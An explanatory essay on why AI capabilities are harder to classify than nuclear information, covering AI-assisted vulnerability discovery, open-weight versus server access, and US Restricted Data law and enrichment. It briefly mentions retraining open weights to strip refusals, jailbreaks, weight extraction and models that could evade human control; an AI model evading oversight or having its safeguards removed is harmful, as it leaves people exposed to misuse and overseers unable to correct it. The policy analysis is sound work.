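# The dual-use problem in AI: why its capabilities are harder to classify than nuclear information

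## What does "dual use" mean, and what would it mean to classify AI?

The dual-use problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difficulty of restricting an AI system's dangerous uses without also losing its useful ones. It resembles older problems with nuclear energy, chemistry and biology. For nuclear energy, the United States has a legal category called Restricted Data, which keeps information about nuclear weapons and their materials secret unless officials declassify it. AI has no such category, and it is not obvious what one would contain.

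A repair to PHP, the programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, shows why. The PHP Foundation had known since 2024 of a weakness in how the language manages memory, but its developers hadn't found a way to attack it or fix it. On 30 July 2026, at the Foundation's request, researchers from the security firm Calif began to audit the code with tools from the AI company OpenAI. Within two weeks they had a working attack, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Under certain conditions, an attacker could run malicious code on a server without logging in. The repair took about two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine, and it came out on 21 October.

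To repair a flaw, a programmer has to know where it is and what triggers it. An attacker needs the same knowledge, so a model that finds a flaw has done the first step of both jobs. The next steps overlap too. The defender often wants a working attack to prove that the flaw is real, and the finished repair can help an attacker because it shows which lines were wrong. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports Google's claim that the framework did this with no human involved. Tom's Hardware also raised an objection to the PHP project: the weakness may have been harmless in practice until AI made it exploitable.

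### Two senses of "dual use"

In export law, "dual use" means having both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a section of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. This definition is slightly broader than "civilian and military", since terrorism is not a military activity. Besides dual-use items, the EAR cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones. In the European Union, dual-use items are those with civil and military purposes, including software, according to EUR-Lex's summary *dual use export controls*. Exporters there also need permission to sell surveillance tools that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression.

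Biologists usually apply the term more widely, to research or technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. The standard reference is the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report after the committee's chairman, Gerald Fink. The committee noted the arms-control meaning of the term, then described a broader dilemma in which the same techniques can be used for human welfare and for bioterrorism.

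One case the National Research Council committee considered was an Australian experiment on the mousepox virus. The researchers wanted to control wild mice by giving them a modified virus that would make them infertile, and they added a gene that they hoped would strengthen the effect. The new virus killed 60% of infected mice, even in a genetically resistant strain, and it also killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the published paper would show people how to make a deadlier smallpox virus. The committee thought the decision to publish was right because earlier papers had already described the techniques, and because other scientists could learn from the result that a virus altered this way could overcome vaccination.

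The National Academies committee doubted that anyone could separate legitimate biology from prohibited biology in advance and in general terms, so it proposed a procedure. Scientists would submit seven classes of experiment for review before starting: those that would defeat a vaccine, confer resistance to drugs, make a microbe more virulent, make it more transmissible, let it infect new hosts, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. Local biosafety committees would look at proposals first and pass hard cases to a national committee. Experiments on the list would need review, but they would not automatically be forbidden or secret.

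The committee wanted scientists and journals to continue deciding what to publish. Where the government had to control the results of fundamental research, the committee wanted it to use formal classification, in line with a 1985 presidential directive. It opposed the looser label "sensitive but unclassified" because it expected vague categories to deter scientists from defensive work.

The same act can be military in the civil-military sense of "dual use" and beneficial in the benefit-harm sense. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but permits research for protection against them, so an army laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine is doing legitimate military work. *AI helps find major security bug in Java*, by Volz and Freedman, reports that Calif found a critical flaw in the Java programming language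 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model, and that its researchers spent the days before the announcement coordinating with government agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A defence ministry that fixes such a flaw in its own network is putting an AI capability to military use without harming anyone.

A civilian label is little assurance of harmless use. Biopreparat, a large part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, operated under civilian cover from 1972 until at least 1992. Individual civilians can also do harm, and they may now need less skill to do it. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described finding a critical flaw in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. It took him six hours and two free AI models. He reported the flaw, but a thief who found it the same way would also have been a civilian.

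*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) observes that AI is dual-use in both senses, and that it is dual-use in the way human intelligence is, since some tasks that need intelligence are benign and others are not. That is true, but it does not help anyone decide what to restrict. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) points out that a kitchen knife also has good and bad uses, and suggests reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Some threshold of that kind seems necessary, because otherwise the label covers nearly everything.

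Governments have not settled on a meaning either. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the phrase "dual-use foundation model" for general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Its examples included models that could help non-experts with weapons of mass destruction and models that could evade human control, a danger that is neither civilian nor military. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, noted that the EU's AI Act does not apply the term to models. The brief found no international agreement on whether advanced AI counts as dual-use.

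### What there is to protect in an AI system

"AI" is too coarse a word for a secrecy rule, because an AI system consists of several things that a person could hide or publish separately. A little notation helps. A model is a function

y = f(x; w)

where x is the input, such as a question, and y is the output, such as an answer. The letter w stands for the weights, a long list of numbers that hold what the model has learned. The architecture, f, is the plan by which the computer combines the input with the weights. Training sets the weights: the computer runs f on examples from the training data, measures how wrong each output is, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

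A capability is a kind of task that the finished function f can do, whether or not the developer intended it. Whether f has a capability depends on how it behaves across many inputs, and the file of weights has no separate entry for it.

| Layer | Can someone copy it? | Does it reveal its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, from a paper or from source code | No. The same plan can serve for conversation, programming or biology |
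| Training method | Yes, though some of the craft may stay with the people who practise it | Seldom. Most methods improve performance on many tasks at once |
| Data | Yes, though the collection may be very large | Partly. A collection of virus genomes shows the subject but not the aim |
| Weights | Yes, exactly, like any other file | No. They are numbers without readable labels |
| Capability | It travels with the weights, and others can reach it by training a model of their own | It shows the task, such as finding flaws in software, but not what the user wants it for |
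| Single output | Yes, like any text | More often than the other layers, but the same text can serve opposite ends |

Every layer is easy to copy, and none reliably shows what it is for. According to the Centre for Future Generations, people can share data, algorithms and models without effort, while the specialised chips needed for training are physical goods and easier to trace. Ideas also spread without a leak, because researchers can reproduce each other's work. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks, often using published source code.

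The purpose of a single output is sometimes clear. A message that asks a bank customer for a password, for example, has few innocent uses. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis stressed that harm depends heavily on context, even for a sentence that calls somebody a dog, which may or may not be an insult. A description of the PHP flaw is a more serious example, because its wording would be much the same in a report to the developers and in a message to a criminal.

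Developers and governments have to test for a model's capabilities because nobody can simply read them from its weights. An evaluation measures what a model can do, or how it behaves, on a chosen set of tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers, with the owner's permission, and look for ways to make a system cause harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

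### Server access and open weights

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends mainly on where the weights are stored. Many companies keep them on their own servers and run the model there, so users send requests over the internet and receive only the output. The company can then use a request filter, which is software that screens inputs and outputs and blocks some of them. Many engineers call this filter a "classifier", a term unrelated to classification as official secrecy. The company can also keep records, close accounts or withdraw the model.

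The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and train it further, including to undo its refusals. The developer cannot filter what users do with their copies or recall them. Much the same openness makes these models valuable to researchers and small firms, who can study and adapt them without asking permission.

Offering a model only through a server does not fully protect it. Someone who steals the weights gets roughly what an open release would have provided. Brundage and colleagues also listed a slower method, in which an outsider sends the model many systematic inputs and infers its parameters from the outputs.

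A company that keeps its model's weights private can give some users more access than others. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system, and Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software. By October it had a programme with three levels of access, in which vetted security professionals face fewer blocks than the public. This kind of arrangement is called trusted access.

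### Ways of keeping information from people

A government classifies information by legally designating it as secret. People with authorised access must protect it and can face legal penalties if they do not.

An export control requires a government licence before an item or technology goes abroad or to a foreign national, but it does not otherwise make the item or technology secret, and companies may sell a controlled item openly at home. It can also cover things that are not information, such as chips. In the EU, an exporter can be a researcher who transmits software electronically, and applicants must tell the authorities who will use the item and for what, according to EUR-Lex. American officials also consider the end use and the end user when they review applications, under Bureau of Industry and Security rules. Licensing officials need to know about the recipient because the item alone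 is often not enough to decide whether to allow the export.

Trade secrecy protects the owner. A company keeps a training method secret because rivals would profit from it, and can sue anyone who steals it. But the company may publish the method whenever it likes, even if it is dangerous, and a rival who works it out independently may use it.

Voluntary withholding means that a company or researcher chooses not to release something for fear of harm, without any legal duty to hold it back. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and with details of flaws that had not yet been fixed. For many of these flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that does not disclose them but lets anyone check later that Anthropic had them at the time. Such withholding works only as long as everyone who knows keeps quiet. The PHP researchers had planned to announce their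 fix on 22 October but announced it a day earlier after details came out early.

A government that wanted to classify "AI" would have to decide which part of it to classify. If it classified an architecture or a training method, others might already have published or rediscovered it. Classifying the weights would keep the whole model from the public, including its harmless uses. Officials could classify a test report showing that a model can design a weapon, but the capability would remain in every copy of the weights. They could also classify a single dangerous output, but the model might produce it again for the next person who asked.

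## How does the United States decide which nuclear information is secret?

In 1946 Congress used subject matter to decide which nuclear information would be secret. It put nearly all information about atomic energy, including much that a power company would need, into one legal category and gave officials the power to release parts of it later. Much civilian reactor science is public today because officials used that power.

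### From voluntary silence to the Atomic Energy Acts

Nuclear secrecy began among physicists. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and by February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, was asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers that could help Germany build a bomb. His first attempt failed. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, a government committee on uranium had no interest in controlling publication, so the scientists did it themselves. By June 1940 they had set up a panel to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Authors would still get credit, because the journals would eventually publish the papers with their original dates.

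One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well inside a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got the wrong answer and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone differently if its scientists had seen the American result. But a Soviet expert noticed how little American journals were publishing about the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

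During World War II, the Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and let people know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that this rule had delayed the bomb, because scientists who knew different parts of the answer could not combine them. Some lawmakers also feared that continued secrecy would hold back research. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, introduced the same month, would have let scientists share basic science freely and restricted only the related technical information.

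Congress found that it could not separate basic knowledge from practical know-how, which one witness said ran into each other in "indescribable confusion". News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada made lawmakers even more cautious, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted both kinds of information.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced that law and, with amendments, is still in force. It defines Restricted Data as all data about any of these subjects:

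1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy.

Data leave the category if officials declassify them or move them to another one. The third part of the definition covers the use of special nuclear material to produce energy rather than weapons. Enriched uranium is a special nuclear material, so an engineer's notes on how to run a power station fueled by it fall within the definition unless officials have declassified the subject. The law therefore covered civilian knowledge from the start.

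### What "born secret" means

Ordinary national-security secrets are governed by an executive order, a directive from the president. A report on a new radar, for example, is unclassified until an authorised official decides that it is secret. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data needs no such decision. It is secret from the moment anyone creates it, so officials call it "born classified" or "born secret".

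A physicist working alone at home could therefore produce Restricted Data and have no right to keep her own notes, since she has no security clearance. The Act does not forbid the work, but it does forbid her to pass the results to people without authorisation. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that anyone who communicates such data can face fines and prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

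According to Quist, the rule assumes that a new discovery in this field might be important enough to need immediate control. It also suited the 1940s, when the government owned essentially all the fissionable material and ran most of the research, so nearly every new fact about atomic energy originated inside a secret programme. With conventional weapons, private firms often developed the technology first and then tried to sell it to the armed forces, so the government had to act to make it secret.

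### Opening the civilian part

Under the 1946 Act, officials could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. The 1954 Act changed the test to whether publication would create "undue risk". Almost any harm could justify secrecy under the old test, while the new one let officials accept some risk in return for a benefit. The 1946 Act had mentioned scientific progress as a reason for spreading information, and the 1954 Act added industrial progress and public understanding.

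Companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower had proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. In April 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge, began issuing permits that gave businesses access to Restricted Data for civilian work, so companies could learn about reactors before the public could. That August the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and around the same time the United States declassified much of its reactor data. Extensive releases continued until 1978.

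Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, defended this policy in 1965. He argued that other countries had their own uranium and scientists and could develop a nuclear capability without American help. If the United States refused to share its technology, he added, they might turn to suppliers who didn't ask for a firm assurance about how they would use it.

Some of the releases later looked like mistakes. Quist reports that some declassified data helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected, and India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the worry. Seaborg could still have been right that those countries would eventually have made the same progress without the data, but delaying them would have had some value.

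Officials could not reverse the releases, because the government understood the Act to make declassification permanent. In 1981 Congress created a weaker category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. It allowed the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's secrecy powers in 1977, to restrict some information without classifying it, including weapons data that had once been Restricted Data. Two years later Congress limited the category to defence programmes. A review group the department set up in 1995 wanted to narrow it further, to nuclear safeguards and physical security. The group thought scientific information that needed protection should stay classified, which is close to what the Fink committee later said about "sensitive but unclassified" biology.

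### How officials decide now

The Department of Energy first published regulations on nuclear classification in 1998. Officials usually call them 10 CFR Part 1045, after their place in the Code of Federal Regulations. The current version is *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

New nuclear information that fits the statutory definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification makes an "initial determination". To classify it, the Director must find that it does fit the definition and that there is reason to expect its release to pose an undue risk to the country's defence and security.

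The Director weighs seven considerations, including whether experts already know the information so widely that keeping it secret would make the whole system less credible. Publication might help someone defeat an American weapon, help another country or a terrorist group make a nuclear weapon, or damage foreign relations. But it might also benefit the public through education, debate or economic growth, or make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable. If the need for secrecy is in significant doubt, the Director must not classify the information. Officials also must not use the category to hide a crime or a mistake, avoid embarrassment, restrain competition, or withhold information that concerns only the environment or people's health and safety.

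This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that data are born secret. Quist, writing about the 1998 version, doubted that the Act allows such discretion. If Congress has already made the data secret, an official can only declassify them, not decline to classify them. In practice, this changes who decides, because a different director at the department has the power to declassify.

The regulations also list 14 subjects that are generally open and six that are generally secret, though an official can argue for an exception. The table groups most of the entries by field.

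| Field | Generally open | Generally secret |
|---|---|---|
| Science and materials | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine; the properties of uranium and plutonium in everyday conditions | Properties of materials in nuclear explosions, where these are mainly useful for weapon design |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except uranium enrichment | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not need, especially those of naval reactors |
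| Production of nuclear material | General descriptions and theory of the processes | Details of the critical steps and components |
| Weapons | General effects of nuclear explosions; the date, place and approximate size of American tests | Detailed designs, including those of retired weapons; weaknesses; deployment and performance |
| Fusion energy | Fusion that uses magnetic fields to hold the fuel | No separate entry |

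Enrichment is the main civilian exception. It increases the share of the kind of uranium that most readily sustains a chain reaction, and the resulting material can be used in both power stations and bombs.

The department provides more exact instructions in classification guides. Each guide lists specific pieces of information by topic and marks each one as unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. When an engineer writes a report, a trained reviewer compares it with the guide and marks it accordingly. The reviewer must stay within their own field of expertise and may not make up an answer where the guides have none.

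When no guide covers the information in a document, the document goes to the Director of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance settles the question. If none does, the Director must make an initial determination and announce the result within 90 days of receiving the document. Until then, everyone must protect the document at least at the Secret level. The new decision can then go into a guide, so the guides cover more questions over time.

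Agencies must keep the guides from people who do not need them, even when the guides are not secret. A private inventor can therefore read the legal definition and the lists of subjects that are generally open or secret, but not the detailed guides that a government engineer uses.

### Declassification

Section 142 of the Act requires officials to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and to release whatever the public can have without undue risk. In practice, the department reviews its guides at least every five years and uses the same seven considerations to declassify topics that no longer meet the standard for secrecy. Members of the public can also propose topics for release. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree to the release, and the president settles any disagreement.

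Ordinary secrets can be declassified automatically on a set date, but Restricted Data never are. A leak does not declassify them either, although the department may consider doing so if the leak is credible enough. People with access to Restricted Data must not comment on whether a published claim is accurate or secret, since even a correction could help a foreign government work out which parts are true.

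Some information is removed from the Restricted Data category but stays secret. It is confusingly called Formerly Restricted Data, and it mostly concerns how the armed forces store, deploy and use nuclear weapons. It has its own category so that soldiers can see it with an ordinary military clearance.

The regulations may not be permanent. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a rule that would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The rule was part of the department's wider plan, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), to put expiry dates on energy regulations. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending then, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 expired, the data would still be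 secret under the Act, but there would be no published procedure for deciding which data are secret.

### When private research becomes secret

The system works most smoothly inside government laboratories, where people have clearances and can consult the guides. It is harder to apply to outsiders. In the 1960s, for example, four companies had permits to do private research on gas centrifuges, a method of enriching uranium. The Commission then asked them to stop, and they did.

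A few years later, questions arose about a private company studying controlled fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. Quist does not name the company, but his description fits KMS Fusion, a Michigan firm that tried to produce fusion with lasers. The hydrogen bomb also depends on fusion, so a company with purely civilian aims could end up working on a subject close to weapon design. Today the list of generally open subjects includes magnetic fusion but does not mention laser fusion.

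Public-interest groups objected to the idea that the government could make private research secret. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the department responded in 1998 with a rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify such information, and that they had to do so in writing and announce it publicly. The regulations still require this, although the announcement need not give details.

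The first case came in June 2001, with the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). SILEX is a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. Officials argued that it could make it easier to enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power stations, and the owners did not contest the decision.

SILEX belongs to a group of technologies that are a partial exception to the born-secret rule. Under department procedures that Quist describes, researchers can work openly on new ways of separating isotopes, which are different forms of the same element, until a method shows reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of special nuclear material. This avoids classifying a great deal of early research that will never work, but inventors lose the freedom to publish at about the time their inventions become valuable.

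Under the Act, a private discovery that fits the definition is secret immediately, but the 1998 rule requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to sign a decision to classify it. A regulation cannot override an Act of Congress, so it is unclear what an inventor may do with the discovery before either official has signed.

### When public facts add up to a secret

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that if an average student could do this, the government needed to guard plutonium more carefully. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

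It is not clear what that means. If the paper contained weapon-design data that met the legal definition of Restricted Data, it was Restricted Data as soon as Phillips wrote it, without any official action. The government may also have made a formal decision about it, but Quist's list of controversies over privately produced data does not include Phillips.

People often cite the story as a reason to doubt that secrecy can keep weapon designs from a determined amateur. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) view the system more favourably. They point out that there have been no widely publicised reports of anyone but a state having a nuclear weapon, and suggest that Restricted Data may deserve some indirect credit. It may, but the same record would be likely if designs were easy to find while plutonium and enriched uranium were hard to get.

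Under the regulations, a classifier may find that a particular combination of public facts is secret, or that a large collection of public material is secret because of how complete it is or how the author has selected and arranged it. Government employees therefore have another check to complete before publication. Journalists normally have no such duty, and most would assume they can print what they learn from public sources.

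In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to hold back parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies that it had already printed.

*The Progressive* refused to do the same in 1979. The writer Howard Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The magazine planned to publish his article, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. The government conceded that the scientific information was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal district judge, with some reluctance, issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

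The government's argument has some merit, because working out which of many public facts matter, and how they fit together, can take years, and an article that supplies the answer saves a reader that work. But a foreign weapons laboratory has its own physicists and could presumably do what Morland did. By suing, the government also publicly confirmed that Morland had got something important right, which is what the department's own rule against commenting on published claims is meant to prevent.

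Other people then published essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the Act can stop someone from publishing conclusions drawn from public sources. According to Quist, this was the only case in which the government went to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. Zhang and Henderson think a court could apply the decision's reasoning to an AI model that assembles nuclear secrets from public facts, although they acknowledge that the decision is not binding.

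## How cleanly does nuclear technology split into civilian and military?

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share their raw material, many of their factories and much of their science, and they diverge only in the last steps. The split is therefore less clean than people who compare AI with nuclear technology often assume. American officials ran into this problem in 1946, when they tried to list which nuclear activities were safe.

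### The "safe" and "dangerous" lists of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, did much of the thinking. Its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. In March the State Department published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

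The consultants wanted an international agency to run the dangerous activities and leave the rest to nations and companies. They called an activity dangerous if it helped with any of three things: obtaining raw materials, producing enough suitable plutonium or uranium-235 (the isotope that enrichment concentrates), or turning that plutonium or uranium into weapons. They called an activity safe if it could not physically contribute to a bomb, even if its operators wanted it to and had very little supervision.

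The consultants classed as safe the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research, small research reactors and, as a marginal case, some large power reactors. They classed as dangerous uranium mining, enrichment, the production and extraction of plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Only the last is purely military. The consultants admitted that the safe reactors could run only on material from dangerous plants. They estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about another kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the agency would own roughly half of any large atomic power industry.

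The safe reactors also depended on "denaturing", which means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works as fuel, but it would not make an effective explosive by the methods of 1946. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" as science advances.

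Public discussion soon misjudged how much safety denaturing could provide. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, gathered some of its leading scientists to clarify the matter, and the State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April. Its twelve signatories included Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg. They explained that a country could remove the added isotope with a smaller version of the wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, and that building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plant already existed, a few months might be enough. They warned against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. For some materials, denaturing would only make a weapon weaker. The scientists still expected denaturing to help, but only within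 a wider system of controls.

### How far reactor fuel is from bomb material

Typical power stations still run on denatured uranium, though few people call it that. Their fuel is mostly uranium-238 with a few per cent of uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235. Typical reactor fuel contains around 4% and weapons uranium around 90%, and by convention uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as low-enriched. By concentration, reactor fuel is much closer to natural uranium than to weapons uranium, but the effort of enrichment is far from proportional to the increase in concentration.

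Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). They start from a function that gives a value to each kilogram of uranium, where x is the fraction of uranium-235 in it:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

An enrichment plant takes in a mass F of feed and divides it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass T of depleted waste, called tails. The work it must do is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

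W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. All the uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in either the product or the tails, which fixes the amount of feed:

F = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.25 kg

That leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for the feed, so

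W ≈ 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.7713) − (218.25 × 4.8689) ≈ 193 SWU

Now suppose the plant works in two steps, stopping at 4% on the way. By the same formula, each kilogram of 4% uranium takes about 5.28 SWU. The number of kilograms needed depends on how rich the second step's waste is. If the waste is as rich as natural uranium, the plant can feed it back in at the start. The second step then needs 27.1 kg of 4% uranium, which took 143 SWU to make. If the second step strips its waste down to 0.3%, it needs only 24.2 kg, which took 128 SWU. The two steps together take 193 SWU in both cases.

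| Enrichment reached | Share of the work done, if later waste goes back in as natural uranium | Share of the work done, if later waste leaves at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74% | 66% |
| 20% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

Reactor fuel is most of the way to weapons material, because most of the unwanted atoms have been removed by the time uranium is rich enough for a power station. In natural uranium, each atom of uranium-235 comes with about 140 others. At 4% uranium-235, which is typical of reactor fuel, it comes with 24. At 20% it comes with four, and at 90%, which is weapons-grade, with about a tenth of one.

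This does not make a stock of reactor fuel nearly a bomb, because the remaining work still requires an enrichment plant. A country that buys its fuel abroad may not have one, but a country that makes its own fuel does and can in principle use it to enrich uranium further. That is a good reason for the Department of Energy to leave enrichment off its list of generally open civilian subjects.

### Plutonium and India's test

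Plutonium can be used to make a bomb without enrichment. When a reactor runs on uranium, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemical processing can separate it from the spent fuel.

Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time, as it usually does in a power station, builds up a larger share of the heavier plutonium isotopes. The resulting reactor-grade plutonium is less convenient for weapons than weapons-grade plutonium. But a 1997 Department of Energy assessment concluded that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a nuclear weapon, rejecting the earlier idea that power stations might make their plutonium unusable in weapons simply by running normally. The United States disclosed in 1977 that it had tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Some critics doubt that the material was much like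 what comes out of a modern power station, and the government has not published its exact composition. But the dispute is about how good such a weapon would be and how hard it would be to make, so it gives little support to a policy that treats the plutonium as harmless.

India showed in May 1974 that a country could reach a nuclear explosion through civilian cooperation. The plutonium came from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India claimed to have kept its word by calling the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Exporting countries were unconvinced and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls.

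The plutonium did not come from a power station, so the test is not evidence about reactor-grade plutonium. The test also does not show that the 1946 lists were wrong. The consultants would have called the Canadian reactor dangerous because it used natural uranium and could make plutonium in quantity. The supplying governments had treated it as civilian because its declared purpose was research.

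### Designs without material

Because civilian and military programmes share so much equipment, secrecy about weapon design might seem to be the main barrier between them. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centres of weapon design, set out to test how effective that secrecy was. It hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Pipkorn and David Dobson, to design a credible nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left the project. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment because officials were wondering which countries would build a bomb next.

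The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified material. A supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow from an experienced designer might have told them they were on the right track. They held security clearances, since anything useful they produced would be born secret. The work took until 1967. According to the National Security Archive (2025), its published conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

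Saying that the Nth Country Experiment found essentially no secrets left in weapon design slightly overstates its result, although the summary attracted attention as an official study with that finding when it came out in 2003, according to *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012). James Frank, a Livermore designer who edited the report, didn't think that any three physicists could have produced the design, since the laboratory chose its recruits strictly and these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the wartime scientists. The government still withholds most of the technical content, a decision that the National Security Archive finds hard to fault even though it has appealed against some of the deletions.

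The experiment tested only design, so the physicists never had to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium. The Archive calls access to these materials the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 based its whole plan on the same barrier. It argued that uranium was indispensable, and that atomic energy would have been vastly harder to control if it could have come from clay or iron.

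Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that monitoring has long focused on the production of fissile material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. This is because enrichment and plutonium extraction need large buildings or give off detectable traces, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. They also describe hedging, in which a government builds up its technical ability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a bomb. Inspectors can measure all the declared material in such a country without learning what its leaders intend.

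### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use in the civil-military sense tells a negotiator little. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe replaced the label with two separate measurements and used them to explain why states manage to limit some weapons by treaty and fail with others.

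Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship, for example, is easy to tell from a cargo ship. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether a country builds and deploys them differently, and how quickly it could convert one into the other. Where the two are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs closer inspection, because a country could pass off a violation as civilian use.

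Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It tends to rise as the technology becomes cheaper and people find more uses for it. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky for the inspected country because inspectors may learn about other weapons or commercial secrets. For example, an inspector looking for armed drones in a drone factory might also see how the company makes its motors and batteries.

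The two measurements give four combinations.

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970. Few obstacles, and states reached agreements with several kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft and artillery. States reached agreements but relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology. States accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", because almost every attempt at agreement failed |

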